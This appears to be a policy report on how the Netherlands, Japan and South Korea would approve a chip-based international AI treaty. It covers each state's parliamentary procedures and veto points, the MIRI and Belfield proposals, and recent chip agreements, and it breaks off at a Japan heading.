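# Ratifying an AI treaty in the chipmaking states: parliaments, firms and veto points in the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea

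## Why a chip-based AI agreement would need the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea

Companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems on thousands of specialised computer chips running together for weeks or months. Several researchers have therefore proposed an international agreement that would limit AI development by controlling who makes the chips, who may buy them and what the owners may run on them. No government has signed such an agreement. Much of what it would have to control is outside the United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI. A few firms in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan make the machines, materials and components needed to make almost every advanced AI chip.

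A treaty binds only the states that accept it, and in a parliamentary democracy acceptance of an important treaty usually needs a vote. Dutch, Japanese and Korean legislators could therefore end up with a say over an agreement that Washington and Beijing had negotiated. (Taiwan, which most governments do not recognise as a state, cannot join treaties in the ordinary way.)

Chips appeal to treaty drafters because inspectors can count them, unlike ideas or software. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) preferred tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because the supply chain has so few companies. They add that monitoring gets politically easier when export controls, which require a government licence to send listed products abroad, keep AI chips in few places. Fewer governments then have to cooperate, but the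 cooperation of each one matters more.

### How an AI chip is made

Most AI chips begin as a design from the American company Nvidia. A factory builds the chip on a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon, by repeatedly laying down a film of material, printing a pattern on it and etching away what the pattern leaves exposed. The largest wafer suppliers, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Sumco, are Japanese, and Japanese chemical companies dominate the market for photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that takes the pattern. Tokyo Electron, Japan's biggest maker of chip equipment, builds the machines that spread the resist and develop it after exposure, as well as tools for depositing and etching films.

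The printing step is called lithography. For the finest patterns, the machine uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose very short wavelength allows very small features. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. The factory most often belongs to TSMC in Taiwan. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, the core processors in AI chips. Most AI chips are made with versions of one TSMC process, which they think only two or three plants can run.

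A fast processor is of little use if data reaches it slowly, so AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of it, and the American firm Micron makes most of the rest. Packaging, the last step, joins the processor and memory into one unit.

Many steps in the AI chip chain have one to three manufacturers worldwide, according to Belfield (2024) in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Belfield compares this with the nuclear trade, where each item on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of states that restricts nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59.

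The three states do not have equal leverage. The Netherlands is home to the only maker of one indispensable machine. South Korean firms share the HBM market with an American competitor. Japan's position rests on many products, some with strong foreign rivals and some with hardly any. In etching and deposition, for example, Tokyo Electron competes with the American firms Applied Materials and Lam Research. China is building its own supply chain, and Scher and colleagues concede that it already makes some notable AI chips.

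### What the proposals would ask of them

The most detailed proposal is a November 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. The MIRI draft is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Its central rule bans training any AI system with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps of a computer. That is somewhat less than developers used for leading models in 2025. An Executive Council, with only the United States and China as members at first, would govern the agreement, and a new inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body, would run it day to day.

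Article VI, which covers chip production, matters most for the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Monitoring would start in the factory and cover high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as well as processors, testing, packaging and assembly. If the inspectorate could not monitor a plant, the plant would have to stop making AI chips until monitoring was possible. The Executive Council could also cap the world's yearly output of these chips to prevent any country from stockpiling them and then leaving the agreement. In effect, two foreign governments could set the size of the market that SK hynix and Samsung sell into.

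Under the agreement, sales of AI chips between member states would have a presumption of approval, but each sale of the machines that make them would need the consensus of the Executive Council, which would weigh the risk that the buyer might divert the machine or leave the agreement. Scher and colleagues treat equipment more strictly because a chip is useful for a few years, while a chip factory can go on producing for many, and they worry about a country that joins, builds up an industry and then withdraws. Read literally, the clause means that ASML could not ship a machine for AI chip production to a Korean customer unless Washington and Beijing both agreed. Equipment for other chips could move freely between members. However, the same EUV machine can print both phone processors and AI processors, so the effect of the rule would depend heavily on a list of covered equipment that the drafters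 left to a future annex.

Article VIII would restrict research into better fabrication of AI-relevant chips and into faster or more efficient AI chip designs. The inspectorate would classify such research as "controlled", which could continue under monitoring, or "prohibited", which could not continue. In an emergency, the head of the inspectorate could change the boundary between the two immediately, for thirty days, without anyone's approval. A company like ASML depends on developing new machines, so the classification of its research would matter more to it than most of the treaty. Each member state would also need an agency with power to punish violations. Where necessary, the state would have to pass implementing legislation, meaning new or amended domestic laws that let it carry out its treaty duties.

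Article XIV lets the Executive Council amend the treaty by consensus among its own members. Other member states may send recommendations, but the Council may ignore them. A parliament that approved the original text would have no vote on later amendments, at least under the treaty's own rules. Under Article XV, a state may withdraw on twelve months' notice, but during that year it must either hand its advanced chipmaking equipment over to control that the Council accepts or make it permanently inoperable. In South Korea, this could well mean the production lines of its two largest chip firms. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such terms go beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which they used as a model for the treaty, requires 90 days' notice.

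The chipmaking states would also have reasons to join. Members could keep making and using AI chips under supervision, while outsiders could buy neither chips nor chipmaking machines from members and would risk sanctions or, as a last resort, military strikes if they pursued superintelligence. Scher and colleagues also expect that the Council might admit states with "specific leverage over AI development", a description that fits the Netherlands, where ASML is based. A seat would answer much of the objection about amendments, and the chipmaking states would probably ask for one.

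Belfield's proposal, the Secure Chips Agreement, is gentler on producers and harder on China. It is modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would export state-of-the-art AI chips only to countries whose regulation of advanced AI met the standards of a new international agency. Belfield notes that the key companies are all in allied countries (the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea) and infers that only these five would need to participate actively.

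Belfield's plan would grow in four phases. In the first, members would give each advanced chip a unique identity and log its transfers in a registry. In the second, they would hold owners answerable for missing chips and audit the registry at random. In the third, they would require security features on the chips themselves, such as a way to confirm a chip's location. They would withhold chips from countries outside the agency only in the fourth phase. The registry could begin with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. None of them is Dutch, Japanese or Korean, so the early burden on those three states would be light. Belfield expects producers to join because they would not want a lightly regulated "compute haven" to undercut their own rules, but admits that the plan would tempt smugglers and could antagonise Beijing.

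### From signature to entry into force

Whether any of these states could block a treaty depends on the clause near the end of its text that sets when it enters into force, meaning when it becomes binding. Governments first negotiate and sign the text. Signature signals support but does not normally bind the state. Next comes approval, which is a parliament's consent to the state being bound. The state then ratifies the treaty by formally telling the other parties that it agrees to be bound.

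The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would outlaw all nuclear test explosions, shows how many years can separate these stages. The United States signed it in 1996, but the Senate, which has to consent to treaties by a two-thirds majority, voted it down in 1999, and the United States has never ratified it. The treaty can enter into force only after 44 listed states have ratified it. The United States is one of them, so its failure to ratify is enough to prevent that. Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea are also on the list, and all three had ratified by the end of 1999, but the treaty is still not in force.

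A required state is one whose ratification a treaty needs to enter into force. The Senate was what political scientists call a veto player, a person or body whose agreement is needed to change policy. Its vote was a veto point, a step in the procedure at which a proposal can fail.

None of the three AI proposals has an equivalent of the list of 44, so none requires the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea to ratify before it takes effect. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would ban AI systems above the same 10²⁴ operations and enter into force sixty days after the second ratification. Any two states could bring it into force, even if neither makes chips. The MIRI draft gives members 120 days from entry into force to gather their larger chip clusters into declared sites, but none of its fifteen articles sets a condition for entry into force. Belfield outlines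 an institution but does not draft a treaty.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China halted AI development, and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest country would catch up, likely within a couple of years. Preventing that means keeping chips and chipmaking machines away from third countries. A treaty between Washington and Beijing would not oblige the Dutch government to refuse ASML an export licence, or South Korea to let inspectors into a high-bandwidth memory (HBM) plant.

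The producers might cooperate on licensing without ratifying anything. They already take part in export controls on advanced chip technology, which Belfield attributes to alliance politics and shared concern about China's capabilities. Scher and colleagues expect that the two powers together could bring nearly all other states along, with sanctions if necessary. Cooperation without ratification seems less likely for production caps, research bans and foreign inspectors, which require much more than a refusal to export. The concern about China that underlies the current controls would also be an odd basis for a treaty that China helped to govern.

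Negotiators could require the chipmaking states to ratify the treaty before it takes effect. This would guarantee that the treaty covered the supply chain from its first day, but any one of these states could delay it for all the others, and the odds of failure would rise with each state added to the list. Alternatively, negotiators could let the treaty take effect without the chipmaking states and try to bring them in later.

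### Where diplomacy stands

Governments are nowhere near that choice. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is binding, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law rather than chips. US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. The first round of talks on AI safeguards ended with nothing signed, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). In the second round, the two governments agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents and on faster work on military crisis communications, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

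US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese summary of the meeting referred in general terms to more cooperation on AI (China Money Network, *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties*, 2026). The two leaders differed widely on regulation, with Trump warning that it could hamper innovation and Xi wanting AI kept under human control (Euronews, *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation*, 2026).

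The United States and China are still adversaries on chips, the
matter a treaty would have to settle. Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent told CNBC that Nvidia's second-tier H200 remained the best chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese firms were ordering few of them while they tried to build their own. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that a trade truce runs until 10 January 2027 and that the leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

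Scher and colleagues sketch one possible path from such talks to their treaty. In the first stage, the two leaders issue a joint declaration ruling out certain uses of AI. The second adds secure communication channels and yearly confidential disclosures about powerful systems. The promises made in Washington and Shenzhen resemble parts of these two stages. Negotiations over training limits and chip production come in the third stage. The fourth is a formal agreement, which is the first step a Dutch, Japanese or Korean parliament might have to vote on.

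## Which agreements must go to parliament

Dutch law requires parliament to approve every treaty unless a listed exception applies. In Japan and South Korea, the government may conclude an agreement alone unless its content falls into one of a few categories. A treaty like the MIRI draft would need parliamentary approval in all three states. A narrower agreement might not, and all three governments have already joined chip arrangements with the United States without seeking parliamentary approval.

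### The Netherlands

Under Article 91(1) of the Dutch Constitution, the government needs prior approval from the States General, the country's two-house parliament, to bind the Kingdom to a treaty or withdraw from one. The document's title makes no difference. In its reply to the Council of Europe's questionnaire for governments, *Treaties not requiring parliamentary approval* (2026), the Netherlands defined a treaty as any legally binding instrument under international law. Dutch officials use "memorandum of understanding" for a policy arrangement without legal force, which needs no parliamentary approval. Lawyers at the foreign ministry judge whether a text is binding and whether parliament has to approve it.

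The exceptions are in section 7 of the Kingdom Act on the Approval and Publication of Treaties, a 1994 law translated in the Centre for International Law's *Compilation of Constitutional and Legislative Provisions on Treaty Practice of the Netherlands*. The government needs no approval for a treaty that:

- belongs to a class that an Act of Parliament has exempted;
- only implements a treaty that parliament has already approved;
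- lasts no more than a year and creates no substantial financial obligations;
- has to stay secret because of exceptional and compelling circumstances;
- extends a treaty that is about to expire; or
- amends an annex whose purpose is to carry out an approved treaty.

None of these exceptions applies if the treaty conflicts with the Constitution.

A permanent, public AI treaty fits none of the exemptions on the list. Its clauses on production monitoring, foreign inspection and export denial would all go to parliament because they bind the state. The Dutch government could probably join a short trial without approval if, for example, several governments agreed to log chip transfers for one year at little cost. To extend the trial, it would have to notify parliament first, and a fifth of the members of either house would then have thirty days to demand the full approval procedure.

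Section 10 of the Act allows the government to accept a treaty before parliament has seen it, but only in exceptional and compelling circumstances. The government must then reserve the right to end the treaty if parliament refuses approval. That right would be hard to reconcile with the MIRI draft's slow and burdensome exit terms.

### Japan

Japan's Cabinet concludes treaties, but Article 73(3) of the Constitution requires it to get approval from the Diet, the national parliament, beforehand or, depending on the circumstances, afterwards. Ebara's *A Study on the Origins of the Government's Opinion* points out that the government concludes some agreements alone, and that this wording leaves open which ones need approval. In practice, the answer comes from the position that Foreign Minister Masayoshi Ohira explained to the lower house's Foreign Affairs Committee on 20 February 1974. The minutes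 of that meeting, *外務委員会議録* (1974), record three categories of agreement that need the Diet's approval.

The first category covers agreements that affect the Diet's power to make law because they would require Japan to pass new legislation or keep existing legislation in place. Ohira also included transfers of territory or administrative authority in this category. The second covers agreements that oblige Japan to spend more than a budget or statute already allows. The third covers politically important agreements that set the basic legal relations between Japan and another country, or among states in general, and therefore require ratification before they take effect. The government may conclude any other agreement as an administrative arrangement, provided it can carry out the terms within approved treaties, existing law and the current budget.

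Foreign inspection would fall under Ohira's legislative category if inspectors needed new powers to enter private factories. Production monitoring would too, if the government needed the power to stop a plant that refused it. Any contribution to the inspectorate's costs that exceeded the budget would fall under his fiscal category. Even if lawyers managed to avoid both categories, a treaty limiting AI development worldwide would be politically important in Ohira's sense, and its drafters would almost certainly require ratification.

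An agreement only to deny exports is harder to classify. Japan already has a licensing system, so officials could refuse licences for chip equipment under existing law, which suggests an administrative arrangement. But a binding promise to keep refusing them would oblige Japan to keep that law, and Ohira named the need to maintain existing legislation as a reason for going to the Diet. A government in a hurry could therefore argue that its existing powers are enough, and an opposition party could answer that the promise needs the Diet's approval.

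In a committee exchange of 4 March 1974, which Hamamoto (2001) reproduced in teaching materials, a member named Ishino raised the risk of letting the executive decide for itself which agreements need Diet approval. If the government made an agreement alone and the Diet later found it unacceptable, Japan would still be obliged to the other country to carry it out. Mori had to apply Ohira's formula as head of the foreign ministry's Treaties Division from 2015 to 2017. In *The Current Practice of Making and Applying International Agreements in Japan*, Mori (2019) calls the formula extremely well crafted but adds that the growing range of foreign business has put it under strain.

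### South Korea

In South Korea, the president concludes and ratifies treaties, and the National Assembly has the right to consent to the kinds specified in Article 60(1) of the Constitution. The English text in the Centre for International Law's *Compilation of Constitutional and Legislative Provisions on Treaty Practice* lists treaties on mutual assistance or mutual security; important international organisations; friendship, trade and navigation; any restriction of sovereignty; peace; an important financial obligation for the state or people; and legislative matters.

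The MIRI draft would meet several of these descriptions. Its Executive Council and inspectorate would surely make up an important international organisation. Letting foreign inspectors halt work at an SK hynix plant would restrict sovereignty, and giving a Korean agency new powers to punish violations would be a legislative matter. A cap on memory production would less clearly count as a financial obligation, because the firms would lose sales without owing anyone money, but it would still need consent as part of the same treaty.

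As in Japan, an agreement that only coordinated export licences could be a borderline case in South Korea. Treaties of friendship, trade and navigation traditionally open commerce, so they are a poor model for an agreement to deny it. If Korean officials already had the power to refuse the licences, the government could argue that the agreement involved no legislative matter.

The government has often won such arguments, since it decides whether a treaty needs consent. Na reports in *The 'Treaty Ratification Consent Right' in a Difficult Position* that South Korea had concluded 3,379 treaties by January 2021 and had sent only 707 of them, about 21 percent, to the Assembly. Many of the rest may have been routine, but some were not. In 2016 the government refused opposition demands for a vote on deploying THAAD, an American missile defence system. Similar disputes arose over a military intelligence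 agreement with Japan and a secret military agreement with the United Arab Emirates.

Since 1992, members in one Assembly after another have introduced bills for a general act on treaty procedure. Each lapsed, partly because the government objected. The 2021 bill had better prospects than most because its sponsor, Hong Ik-pyo, was the ruling party's policy chief. It would have required the government to submit its plans for concluding a treaty and to report on the talks while they were under way. At present, Na explains, the Assembly can only accept or reject a treaty as it stands if it receives the treaty after its conclusion. Foreign Minister Chung Eui-yong opposed the bill as an excessive restriction on the president's authority. For an AI treaty, early reporting could matter more than the final vote, because members could object to a production cap while negotiators could still change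 it.

### Amendments by a council

None of the three constitutions specifically covers a treaty that a council can amend by itself, as under the MIRI draft, so what follows is inference from their general rules.

Dutch law comes closest to settling whether parliament must approve later amendments. Article 92 of the Constitution allows a treaty to confer legislative, executive and judicial powers on an international institution. By approving the MIRI draft, the States General would probably give the Council the power to amend it, and a later amendment would be a Council decision rather than a new treaty. If that reading is right, the amendment would not need a second approval. Under Article 94, a Council decision that was binding on all persons would also take precedence over Dutch statutes.

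A more immediate concern is that Dutch law does not require parliament to approve amendments to the kind of annex that would hold the MIRI draft's equipment list. The list could therefore grow to cover more of ASML's machines without another vote in parliament. Parliament can keep control over changes to the annex by writing a reservation into the act approving the treaty, but it would have to do so when it first approves the treaty.

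In Japan, Ohira's test depends on content, so an amendment that Japan itself negotiated and accepted would go to the Diet if it needed new law or new money, but not if it fell within existing powers. Ohira mentioned a precedent that resembles a chip quota. In 1973, while the Diet was considering a revision of the Japan–US nuclear agreement, the government promised to report to the committee's directors any later change, made by an exchange of notes, to the ceiling on enriched uranium supplied to Japan, but it did not promise them a vote.

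If the Council adopted an amendment without Japan's participation, the Diet would have nothing to approve under Article 73(3), because the Cabinet would have concluded nothing. The Diet's main protection would be its power to refuse to pass the necessary domestic legislation, which would leave Japan in breach. South Korea's Assembly would be in much the same position, because Article 60(1) gives it a say over treaties that the president concludes and ratifies, and the president would do neither. A government with a seat on the Council could veto amendments, but its parliament would gain control only if it could instruct the government how to vote.

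### Chip agreements that avoided a vote

In January 2023, officials from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding in Washington on restricting exports of chipmaking equipment to China. The governments published no text, and no parliament approved it as a treaty. The Dutch and Japanese governments then tightened their own export rules. An agreement limited to export denial can work this way, with each state using its own licensing system in parallel with the others. Without a published text, outsiders cannot check whether the three governments made binding promises, and so cannot judge whether they were right to bypass parliament.

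Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on supply chains for chips and AI, is more open. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) lists Japan, the United States, Australia, Israel, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom as having signed its declaration on 12 December 2025. The Netherlands took part in the meeting but did not sign, according to Asia Economy's *U.S. State Department*. Dutch trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma signed on 23 June 2026, the same day as the European Commission. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*, reported that the Dutch government had waited to move together with its European partners. In that explanation, the six-month delay was a diplomatic choice and parliamentary procedure played no part.

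IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026) describes the Pax Silica declaration as non-binding and imposing no direct financial obligations on the Netherlands. On that description, it falls outside the Dutch definition of a treaty, and it gives Japan and South Korea no new legal or fiscal duty that would require a vote. Signing it also gave the Dutch no legal protection against the MATCH Act, a bill that would let the United States block ASML from selling and servicing some of its older machines in China. According to Gore-Langton, those machines make up about a fifth of the company's expected revenue for 2026. Sjoerdsma had gone to Washington mainly to argue against the bill.

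Governments have used the same form for AI safety. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch foreign ministry published on 10 November as a "diplomatic statement", affirms a common responsibility for safe AI and calls for cooperation. A text this general is easy to sign because each government can still decide what to do next.

### South Korea's investment memorandum

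Some agreements labelled non-binding still go to parliament. In 2025 South Korea promised to invest $350 billion in the United States in return for lower tariffs. The White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump's Meeting* (2025) divides the sum into $150 billion for shipbuilding and $200 billion for other investments, and sets a general tariff of 15 percent on Korean goods. *대한민국 정부와 미합중국 정부 간의 전략적 투자에 관한 양해각서* (2025), an unofficial Korean translation of the investment memorandum, includes chips and AI among the fields it names. The US president selects the projects for the $200 billion on the recommendation of an investment committee.

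Korean politicians argued over whether the Assembly should consent to the memorandum itself, which they called ratification, or pass a special law to carry it out. The ruling Democratic Party at first promised both. On 30 October its leader, Jeong Cheongrae, said the Assembly would start the consent process at once (Asia Economy, *Special Law or Parliamentary Ratification?*, 2025). The party was also preparing a special law so that exporters would not have to wait for lower tariffs. The two governments signed the memorandum on 14 November. Three days later Kim Youngbae, the party's secretary on the foreign affairs committee, told a radio interviewer that a memorandum differs fundamentally from a treaty and that consent to the whole package would be inappropriate.

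The opposition People Power Party relied on the financial clause of Article 60(1), arguing that a $350 billion commitment was plainly an important burden on the people, whatever the document was called. Asia Economy reported that the party also argued that key terms were still open and a pending Assembly vote would give Korean negotiators leverage. In Asia Economy's *First Budget of the Lee Administration* (2025), the party's floor leader, Song Eonseok, called it a contradiction for the government to sign a memorandum with no legal force and then pass a binding law to implement it. The party feared that the result would bind only South Korea.

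Pressure from Washington ended the argument over ratification before anyone had settled the constitutional question. In January 2026 Trump threatened to raise the tariff from 15 to 25 percent, complaining that the Assembly had not acted. Democratic Party members of the foreign affairs committee then urged the opposition to stop insisting on ratification, according to Asia Economy's *Ruling Party Foreign Affairs Committee Urges People Power Party to Stop Insisting*. On 12 March the Assembly passed the special law by 226 votes to 8, with 8 abstentions (JURIST, *South Korea commits $350 billion to US strategic industries*, 2026). The bill passed 106 days after its introduction, according to Digital Today.

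The Assembly voted on how South Korea would pay for and supervise the investments, but it never voted on consent to the memorandum. The law set up a state investment corporation and review committees. The government has to report to the Assembly before going ahead with an investment but does not need its approval (Asia Economy, 2026). In September, *Gov't to brief Nat'l Assembly on 1st US-bound investment project* (The Korea Herald, 2026) reported plans for the first such briefing. Two days before that report, President Lee Jae Myung had said that the two countries were renegotiating parts of the package (Jung, 2026, *Lee says $350 billion US investment plan delayed over unresolved terms*).

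### Treaty or memorandum

Speed is the main argument for a non-binding form. Japan and South Korea signed the Pax Silica declaration at the meeting that launched it, without needing time in a legislative calendar. Such texts are also easy to revise, which is useful when chip technology changes every year or two. But the speed advantage can shrink considerably when an arrangement needs money or new institutions, as the Korean memorandum shows. South Korea took four months to move from signature to a law, and Osterberg (2026), in *Continued Anticipation for Strategic Projects Under the U.S.-South Korea Investment MOU*, noted that it still had no project to announce in August. Japan, which had its own investment deal with Washington and took a more ad hoc approach, had already announced several.

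Osterberg thinks South Korea gained something from the delay, since a statute with its own corporation and funding is harder to undo than Japan's looser arrangement. That is a fair point about Korean commitment, but it also supports the opposition's complaint, because the law binds South Korea and not the United States. Osterberg also attributes some of the delay to vague drafting, such as a reference to "U.S. ownership" of projects that does not specify whether the ownership is private or public. Treaties can be vague too, but a parliament that must consent to a text can ask what it means before doing so.

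The form of an AI agreement would depend on what it required of the chipmaking states. A memorandum could probably cover shared licensing policy and the early registry stage of Belfield's plan, because governments already have the powers to do much of that. It would be a weak basis for production caps or factory inspections. These would probably need domestic legislation in all three states, so parliaments would still vote, but on the implementing law instead of the agreement. A memorandum would also do little to stop a country from leaving, since that country would not have to give the others notice and could keep its machines.

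## How each parliament votes on a treaty

An AI treaty with production caps and foreign inspectors would have to go to parliament in all three states, but the voting rules differ. In the Netherlands, most treaties pass without a vote unless thirty members of the lower house or fifteen senators ask for one. Japan's lower house can approve a treaty that the upper house has rejected. South Korea's single chamber decides by simple majority after a committee has considered the treaty.

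### From the Dutch cabinet to parliament

Dutch members of parliament would probably hear of an AI treaty before it was signed. The Kingdom Act on treaties requires the foreign minister to send them a periodic list of treaties under negotiation, giving each treaty's subject, the other parties and the ministries involved. The minister may leave a treaty off the list, or report it in confidence, if the Kingdom's interests require secrecy.

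Once negotiators have agreed on a text, the foreign ministry takes it to the Dutch cabinet, the Council of Ministers. The cabinet normally decides on signature and on the approval procedure at the same time (Morijn and van Vugt 2024, *Evaluatie van de Rijkswet van 21 april 2017*, an evaluation for the foreign minister). A cabinet divided over ASML could therefore stop the treaty before parliament had seen it. Signature does not yet bind the Netherlands to the treaty's terms, but it does oblige the state to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose.

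The government must then consult the Council of State, its highest advisory body. The Council checks the treaty against the Constitution and existing law, and may recommend a vote in place of tacit approval. It cannot change the treaty, because the text is already final, but it may propose reservations, which exclude or alter a treaty duty for the state that makes them. Its advice does not bind the government. *The Parliamentary Participation in the Treaty-Making Process of the Netherlands* (van Dijk and Tahzib, 1991), written by two members of the Council and its staff, describes advice against submitting a treaty as very exceptional. It gives the example of the 1990 Schengen agreement on open borders, which the government submitted anyway.

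The Kingdom of the Netherlands also includes Aruba, Curaçao and Sint Maarten in the Caribbean. Their governments can keep an economic or financial treaty from applying to their islands if they consider it harmful. That would not normally stop the Kingdom from ratifying for the Netherlands alone.

### Tacit approval

Tacit approval begins when the government sends the treaty to both chambers with an explanatory note and the Council of State's advice. If nobody demands a vote within thirty days, parliament has approved the treaty. Either chamber can demand a vote, and so can a fifth of the members of either one (30 of 150 in the House of Representatives or 15 of 75 in the Senate). If the treaty concerns one of the Caribbean countries, that country's minister in The Hague can also demand one. At least twenty of the thirty days must fall outside a parliamentary recess, so the government cannot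 use the summer recess to get a treaty approved unnoticed.

Most Dutch treaties pass by tacit approval. Morijn and van Vugt found that the government submitted 448 treaties or plans to leave treaties between January 2012 and the end of 2022, and that 345 of them (77 percent) received tacit approval. Approval took about 200 days on average, and neither chamber refused any.

The MIRI draft would almost certainly not qualify for the tacit procedure. The Dutch government told the Council of Europe that treaties cannot be approved tacitly if they need implementing legislation, may conflict with the Constitution or seem likely to cause debate in parliament. A treaty that only set up a chip registry under existing law might still qualify, though thirty members could then force a vote.

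Members did this ten times in those eleven years. None of the treaties was defeated, but the delays were long. The time between a treaty's submission and the law approving it averaged 462 days in the seven cases before July 2017 and 820 days in the three later ones. One of those three, a treaty on an international migration-policy centre, took 1,281 days, partly because the House of Representatives shelved it as politically controversial after the cabinet fell in January 2021. The other two still averaged about 590 days.

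Debate took up little of that time. Morijn and van Vugt found that a few parties asked a modest number of questions, few members attended the lower house debates, and the Senate passed all three bills without asking any questions. Three cases are too few for a forecast, but they show that a small group with no hope of winning the final vote can still delay a treaty by more than a year.

### Express approval

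Express approval requires an Act of Parliament. The government introduces a bill to approve the treaty, and the House of Representatives votes on it, followed by the Senate. The bill needs a simple majority in each chamber, and neither chamber has a deadline.

The House of Representatives cannot amend the treaty itself. If it wants different terms, it has to reject the bill and ask the government to reopen negotiations. However, it can amend the bill to add, delete or rewrite Dutch reservations as far as international law allows. Van Dijk and Tahzib give the example of the European Convention on the Suppression of Terrorism, where the House made the government's proposed reservation more absolute. Unless an AI treaty prohibited reservations, members could use this power to exempt some of ASML's research, for example.

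The Senate can only accept or reject the bill. In the 1980s it rejected the bill to approve an agreement for a European Foundation and advised the government to renegotiate. After both chambers have approved a treaty, the government can still decide not to ratify it, but it must tell parliament at once.

### When the Dutch need a two-thirds majority

Article 91(3) of the Dutch Constitution requires two-thirds of the votes cast in each chamber to approve a treaty that conflicts with the Constitution or makes such a conflict necessary. If every member voted, 51 members of the lower house or 26 senators could block such a treaty.

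A simple majority decides whether the rule applies. The bill has to state that parliament is approving the treaty under Article 91(3), and the lower house can insert or remove that statement by ordinary amendment. A majority that wanted the treaty could therefore decide that a simple majority was enough to approve it. In *De constitutionele bepalingen over verdragen die van de Grondwet afwijken*, a Utrecht University report for the interior ministry, Besselink recalls that the politician Romme identified 23 variants of possible disagreement among the government and the two chambers, and compared them to a Saturday newspaper puzzle.

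In practice, parliament has seldom used the rule. Besselink counted four cases up to the early 2000s:

- the treaty for a European Defence Community, approved in 1954;
- the transfer of New Guinea to Indonesia in 1962;
- the treaty for the Lockerbie bombing trial, where the Senate applied the rule because it agreed with the Council of State that the treaty departed from the Constitution; and
- the statute of the International Criminal Court, approved in 2001.

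The government applied the two-thirds rule "as far as necessary" to the statute of the International Criminal Court because the statute might conflict with the immunities of the king and of members of parliament. It saw no conflict in giving an international court the power to try people. Several senators found this odd, since the immunities seemed minor to them compared with the court's jurisdiction. The cabinet defended its approach in *Kabinetsstandpunt art. 91, derde lid, van de Grondwet* (de Graaf 2004), a paper by the minister for government reform. In the cabinet's view, the rule applies only if a treaty departs from a specific constitutional provision, read in the light of its purpose and history. The cabinet considered conflict with the "spirit" of the Constitution too vague a test, and held that even a substantial transfer of powers to an international organisation is not enough.

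By that test, foreign inspection of chip factories would probably not need a two-thirds majority. Article 12 of the Constitution protects homes against entry, not factories. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the Netherlands joined in the 1990s, already lets international inspectors into private chemical plants, and it is not among Besselink's four cases. Article 14 provides for compensation when the authorities destroy property or make it unusable in the public interest, which could matter if the Netherlands left the treaty and had to disable chipmaking equipment. But the state could pay that compensation without breaching the treaty, so a conflict seems unlikely here too.

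The limits on research carry more risk. Under Article 7, nobody needs prior permission to publish thoughts or opinions through the press. If the inspectorate could require engineers to clear papers on chip fabrication before publication, opponents could cite Article 7.

Binding amendments by the Executive Council are harder to judge. De Graaf pointed out that Article 92, which lets a treaty give powers to international organisations, does not distinguish major powers from minor ones. He added that granting a power that does not exist in the Dutch legal order cannot conflict with the Constitution. No Dutch authority could ever set the world's output of AI chips, so by his argument, giving the Council that power would not conflict with the Constitution.

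It is less clear whether the Council would count as an international organisation. When the Council of State reviewed the 1990 Schengen agreement, it doubted that Article 92 covered the agreement's Executive Committee, which was made up of member governments' representatives. The Dutch government agreed that the committee was not an organisation but wanted to treat its decisions as if they came from one. Van Dijk and Tahzib thought it more correct to see those decisions as new agreements, which parliament could reserve the right to approve. In a 2001 debate in the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch Senate, a speaker recalled the foreign minister saying that Article 92 did not apply to decisions of the Criminal Court's assembly of member states, so the Netherlands would have to ratify any amendment the assembly made to the court's statute.

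If the Dutch government took the same view of the MIRI draft's Executive Council, every amendment would need approval in The Hague, which the draft does not allow for. But the draft creates a standing inspectorate under the Executive Council, so it looks more like an organisation than the Schengen committee did. Most likely, Article 92 would apply and a simple majority would be enough, though the Council of State would certainly raise the issue.

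The test for whether a treaty departs from the Constitution could also change. A speaker in the Eerste Kamer noted in its 2018–19 session that two state commissions on constitutional reform had advised a broader reading. Under that reading, the Executive Council's powers would be an obvious reason to require a two-thirds majority.

### Japan

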